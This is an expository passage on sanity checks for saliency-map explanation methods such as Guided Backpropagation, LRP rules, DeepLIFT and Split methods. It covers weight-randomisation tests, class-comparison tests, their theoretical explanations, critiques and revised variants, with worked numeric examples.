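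For Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, the result of the randomisation test depends on whether the attributions keep their signs. Adebayo and colleagues found that the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. The rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the weights are. Suppose four pixels have the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and randomisation changes their gradients from (1, −1, 1, 1) to (−1, 1, 1, −1). The map changes from (0.9, −0.8, 0.1, 0) to (−0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0). The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values and −0.8 for the signed ones. The same applies to LRP-0 wherever it equals Gradient×Input.

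### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why Guided Backpropagation's output does not depend on the class in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights.

In a small example of the mechanism, an image patch has two pixels with values (1, 1), and the network has the filters (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Two units use each filter, one with weight 1 to the class and the other with weight −1. The first two filters respond with 1 and are active, while the other two respond with −1 and are inactive.

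| Method | Units that pass a signal back | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | both copies of each active filter, with opposite signs | (0, 0) |
| DeconvNet | the positive copy of all four filters | (0, 0) |
| Guided Backpropagation | the positive copy of each active filter | (1, 1) |

Guided Backpropagation reproduces the patch. The gate for active units keeps only filters that resemble the patch, and the backward ReLU blocks negative gradients, which prevents the filters' signals from cancelling. If the positive and negative weights are swapped for another class, one positive copy of each filter remains, so the map is the same.

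In a large random network the signals do not cancel exactly, so the gradient and DeconvNet produce noise. Nie and colleagues prove that the output of Guided Backpropagation approaches the input image as the number of filters grows. Small filters make this easier because each one has only a few pixels to recover. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced the image better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

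DeconvNet has no gate that restricts the signal to active units, but max pooling has a similar effect because its winner-take-all rule almost always sends the signal to an active unit. When the researchers added a max-pooling layer to their random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable copy of the photograph. The copy is imperfect because a pooling window may contain several active units or none, which might explain the texture-like artefacts in DeconvNet maps. An equal-share rule would also send the signal to inactive units and should therefore weaken the recovery, but the researchers tested only the winner-take-all rule.

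In a trained network, the convolutional layers filter out parts of the image, such as patches without edges. This makes the map look selective, but the filtering is nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The gradient maps differed far more than those of the other two methods. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, which made VGG-16 classify it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two maps stayed almost the same.

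### Why positive-only rules lose the class

LRP-z+ fails for a different reason. Its backward step through a layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix, in which each column lists how one upper unit divides its relevance among the lower units. If $R^{(n)}$ is the relevance near the output and $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are the matrices from the lowest layer to the highest, the pixel map is

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \, R^{(n)}$$

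For two classes on the same photograph, the matrices are identical and only $R^{(n)}$ differs. Under LRP-z+ no entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1 if there are no biases. As an example, suppose every layer has the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The class "cat" starts with all its relevance on the first upper unit and "dog" with all of it on the second.

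| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

The maps differ in which pixel matters more after one layer, but they are practically identical after five. Each additional layer replaces the columns of the product with weighted averages of those columns, so the columns move closer together.

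Eventually all columns are multiples of a single vector $c$, which makes the product a matrix of rank one:

$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \approx c\,\gamma^\top, \qquad R^{(0)} \approx (\gamma^\top R^{(n)})\, c$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the class can change the scale or sign of the map but not its shape. The map can still look sensible because the vector $c$ depends on the photograph and on the weights of the lower layers.

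Sixt and colleagues prove this convergence for non-negative matrices under certain conditions, including that the sequence of matrices has a limit. A real network has a finite number of different layers, so the theorem does not determine how far its maps converge. The researchers therefore measured the convergence by starting the backward pass with two random relevance vectors and computing the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of the results at lower layers.

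For most of the modified rules tested on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, including LRP-z+ and α2β1, the similarity was at least 0.99. Even in a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, the median for LRP-z+ was above 0.999999. On a VGG-16 example, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. Rectified Gradient also failed, although it had the best result on Kim and colleagues' noise-patch test, where a map can do well by avoiding an uninformative patch even if it doesn't depend on the class.

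Negative entries can keep the maps for different classes distinct. If the columns of the matrix are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the maps after five layers are (16.5, −15.5) for "cat" and (−15.5, 16.5) for "dog". The two maps have opposite signs, but their values have grown, and they would look nearly alike in absolute value. The result for α2β1 shows that negative entries do not guarantee a difference. With α = 5 and β = 4, the maps converged less on VGG-16 but were rather noisy.

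Neither LRP-0 nor DeepLIFT converged. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight turns one into the other, so the two keep mixing. When Sixt and colleagues removed this conversion, each kind of relevance passed through its own chain of matrices, and the maps converged as the theory predicts. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT maps change when the weights are random.

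Composites solve part of the problem. With LRP-0 in the three fully connected layers of VGG-16, the map reacts to changes near the output, but mostly by making whole regions stronger or weaker while the fine detail within them stays the same. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the composite maps still converged. The change in whole regions could explain why LRP did well on Rao and colleagues' grid of four photographs despite using z+ in most convolutional layers, because a map only has to strengthen the correct quarter of the grid to score well there.

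### The split methods after randomisation

Zimmermann and Loho applied a short version of the weight test to the methods from their pooling comparison. They replaced the weights of the last three layers of VGG-16 with Gaussian noise and compared the maps on their ImageNet-S photographs. The table shows some of the results, with signed rank correlations. SplitCAM and SplitGrad use α = 0.40. Lower values mean that the map changed more. (The arrows in the original table point the other way, but the text explains that lower similarity is better.)

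| Method, layer and pooling rule | HOG | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, 7, winner-take-all | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.456 |
| SplitLRP, 7, convexity-preserving | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| SplitLRP, 19, convexity-preserving | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.562 |
| SplitLRP, 26, winner-take-all | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.446 |
| SplitCAM, 14, winner-take-all | 0.724 | 0.389 | 0.303 |
| SplitCAM, 14, convexity-preserving | 0.724 | 0.194 | 0.174 |
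| SplitGrad, 12, winner-take-all | 0.706 | 0.454 | 0.174 |
| SplitGrad, 12, convexity-preserving | 0.677 | 0.711 | 0.174 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |

Whether SplitLRP passes depends on the similarity measure. Its explanations show no dependence on the last three layers when compared by rank correlation, but more dependence than those of DeepLIFT or Gradient×Input when compared by SSIM.

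The SSIM of two patches $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{k_1 + 2\, m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \cdot \frac{k_2 + 2\, v_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the means of the patches, $v_A$ and $v_B$ their variances and $v_{AB}$ their covariance, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. If randomisation multiplies every value by 0.4, the rank correlation stays at 1, but each fraction falls to about 0.69 and the SSIM to 0.48. This is close to the SplitLRP results. Unless the researchers rescaled the maps first, a change of scale alone could explain these values. The HOG similarity of 0.99 or more also suggests that the pattern hardly changed.

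Zimmermann and Loho attribute SplitLRP's insensitivity to its non-negative weights, which make gradients grow so much during the backward pass that changes in the last layers become insignificant. The rank-one argument of Sixt and colleagues seems to fit even better, because the backward pass through the two streams is a chain of non-negative matrices. SplitCAM and SplitGrad shift the gradients at each layer, which introduces negative values and breaks the chain.

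SplitCAM and SplitGrad changed more than SplitLRP on all three measures. Zimmermann and Loho also describe the similarities for SplitCAM and SplitGrad as substantially lower than those of all the baselines, particularly for rank correlation and SSIM, but their table supports this only for SSIM. Gradient×Input has a lower rank correlation than every version of SplitCAM and SplitGrad, and several older methods have a much lower HOG similarity.

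The pooling rule also affects the rank correlation, but neither rule is consistently more sensitive to the weights. For SplitCAM at layer 14, the rank correlation with the convexity-preserving rule is half that with winner-take-all, although both rules had nearly the same localisation and faithfulness scores at this α. For SplitGrad at layer 12, the rank correlation is lower with winner-take-all.

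### Noise and surviving activations

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the weight test cannot rank methods. They noticed that Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly on it but clearly beat gradient methods on faithfulness, which they tested on three networks by blurring the most relevant patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They give two explanations for the disagreement.

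First, noise improves the score. Two independent noise maps have a covariance of zero, which makes the second fraction of the SSIM almost zero. Binder and colleagues prove that no map process with a non-negative covariance can achieve a lower expected SSIM in absolute value. In the supplement, they prove similar results for rank correlation and a normalised squared distance, so switching to either measure does not help. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage unrelated to the quality of their maps.

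The second is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. A pixel that has no effect on the trained lower layers cannot affect the output, whatever the layers above do. When the researchers randomised VGG-16 above layer 12, a lake and a lawn remained irrelevant in the LRP maps, as they should have. (For pooling layers, these maps shared relevance in proportion to the squared activations, the rule with $p = 2$ from earlier.)

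Large activations also tend to stay important after weights are randomised. If a group of activations makes a positive contribution under random weights, the probability that an equal number of activations, each at most a fifth as large, will contribute more is at most about 6%. In networks with skip connections, part of the signal bypasses the random layer. After Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed only a little.

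These are good reasons not to expect a similarity of zero, but they only partly defend the rules that failed. If most photographs contain one main object, a map that highlights every object will do well on a faithfulness test even if it cannot distinguish between classes. The two tests may therefore disagree simply because they measure different things. The argument about surviving activations also does not apply to comparisons between two classes in a trained network, because the network has not changed. The argument about noise still applies, since noisy maps for two classes will differ too.

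The training task can also affect the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined two objects in each image and trained a separate network to recognise each one. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered for the task, and both gave clearly different maps on a random network. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues, who also found that the trained convolutional layers determine which parts of the image remain in the map. The two networks had different lower layers because they were trained on different tasks, whereas a single network uses the same lower layers for every class.

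### Revised weight tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two changes to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes some of the noise that improves gradient methods' scores. As expected, the SSIM rose for gradient methods and hardly changed for LRP-z+ and Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise removed by averaging explains only about a tenth of the gap.

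Efficient MPRT does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's values into 100 bins and computes the entropy $h$ of the resulting histogram, then does the same for the map of a fully randomised network, with entropy $\hat{h}$. The score is

$$\frac{\hat{h} - h}{h}$$

A positive score means that the map became more disordered, as one would expect if it reflected a network whose learned parameters had been randomised. Random maps usually rank lower on this test than on the original, and Guided Backpropagation moves above the gradient. The test's weakness is that a histogram doesn't record positions, so if randomisation moved a bright spot from the cat to the sky without changing its values, the score would be zero.

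Hedström and colleagues also recommend randomising from the bottom up, so that no strong features from the trained lower layers remain. Explanations from all methods changed more in this order, including those from LRP-z+ and Guided Backpropagation. However, this order makes the test less suitable for detecting the failure that Sixt and colleagues describe. The lower layers determine the shape of a converged map, so randomising them changes the map even if the map does not depend on any of the layers above. Randomising the whole network at once has the same drawback.

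Hedström and colleagues checked the tests themselves by measuring whether each test's results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. One of the revised versions scored highest every time, but often by less than the uncertainty.

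The original test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it with Pearson's correlation and rank correlation, and found greater similarity with Pearson's. Zimmermann and Loho mention the criticism by Binder and colleagues and treat the test as a complementary check.

### What passing or failing shows

Passing the weight test is weak evidence for a method, because fresh random noise also passes perfectly. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods, including LRP-z+, and all of them pass by that standard. Among methods that pass, lower similarity between the explanations before and after randomisation does not mean a better explanation.

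Failing is more informative, provided the output changed and the result holds for signed maps, after rescaling, and on more than one similarity measure. A map that stays the same when the last layers are randomized cannot explain what those layers contribute, but it may still be useful when the lower layers contain the answer. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans, where local features can be enough to detect Alzheimer's disease.

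When a trained network can recognise both a cat and a dog in one photograph, the class comparison is clearest if a method fails it, because a map that looks the same for "cat" and "dog" cannot show why the network preferred one to the other. If the maps differ, how they differ still matters. One could measure the share of relevance on the cat when explaining "cat" and subtract the share there when explaining "dog". A useful map might score 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Random noise and an edge detector would both score about zero, whereas under a plain similarity measure a map would score better for being noisy.
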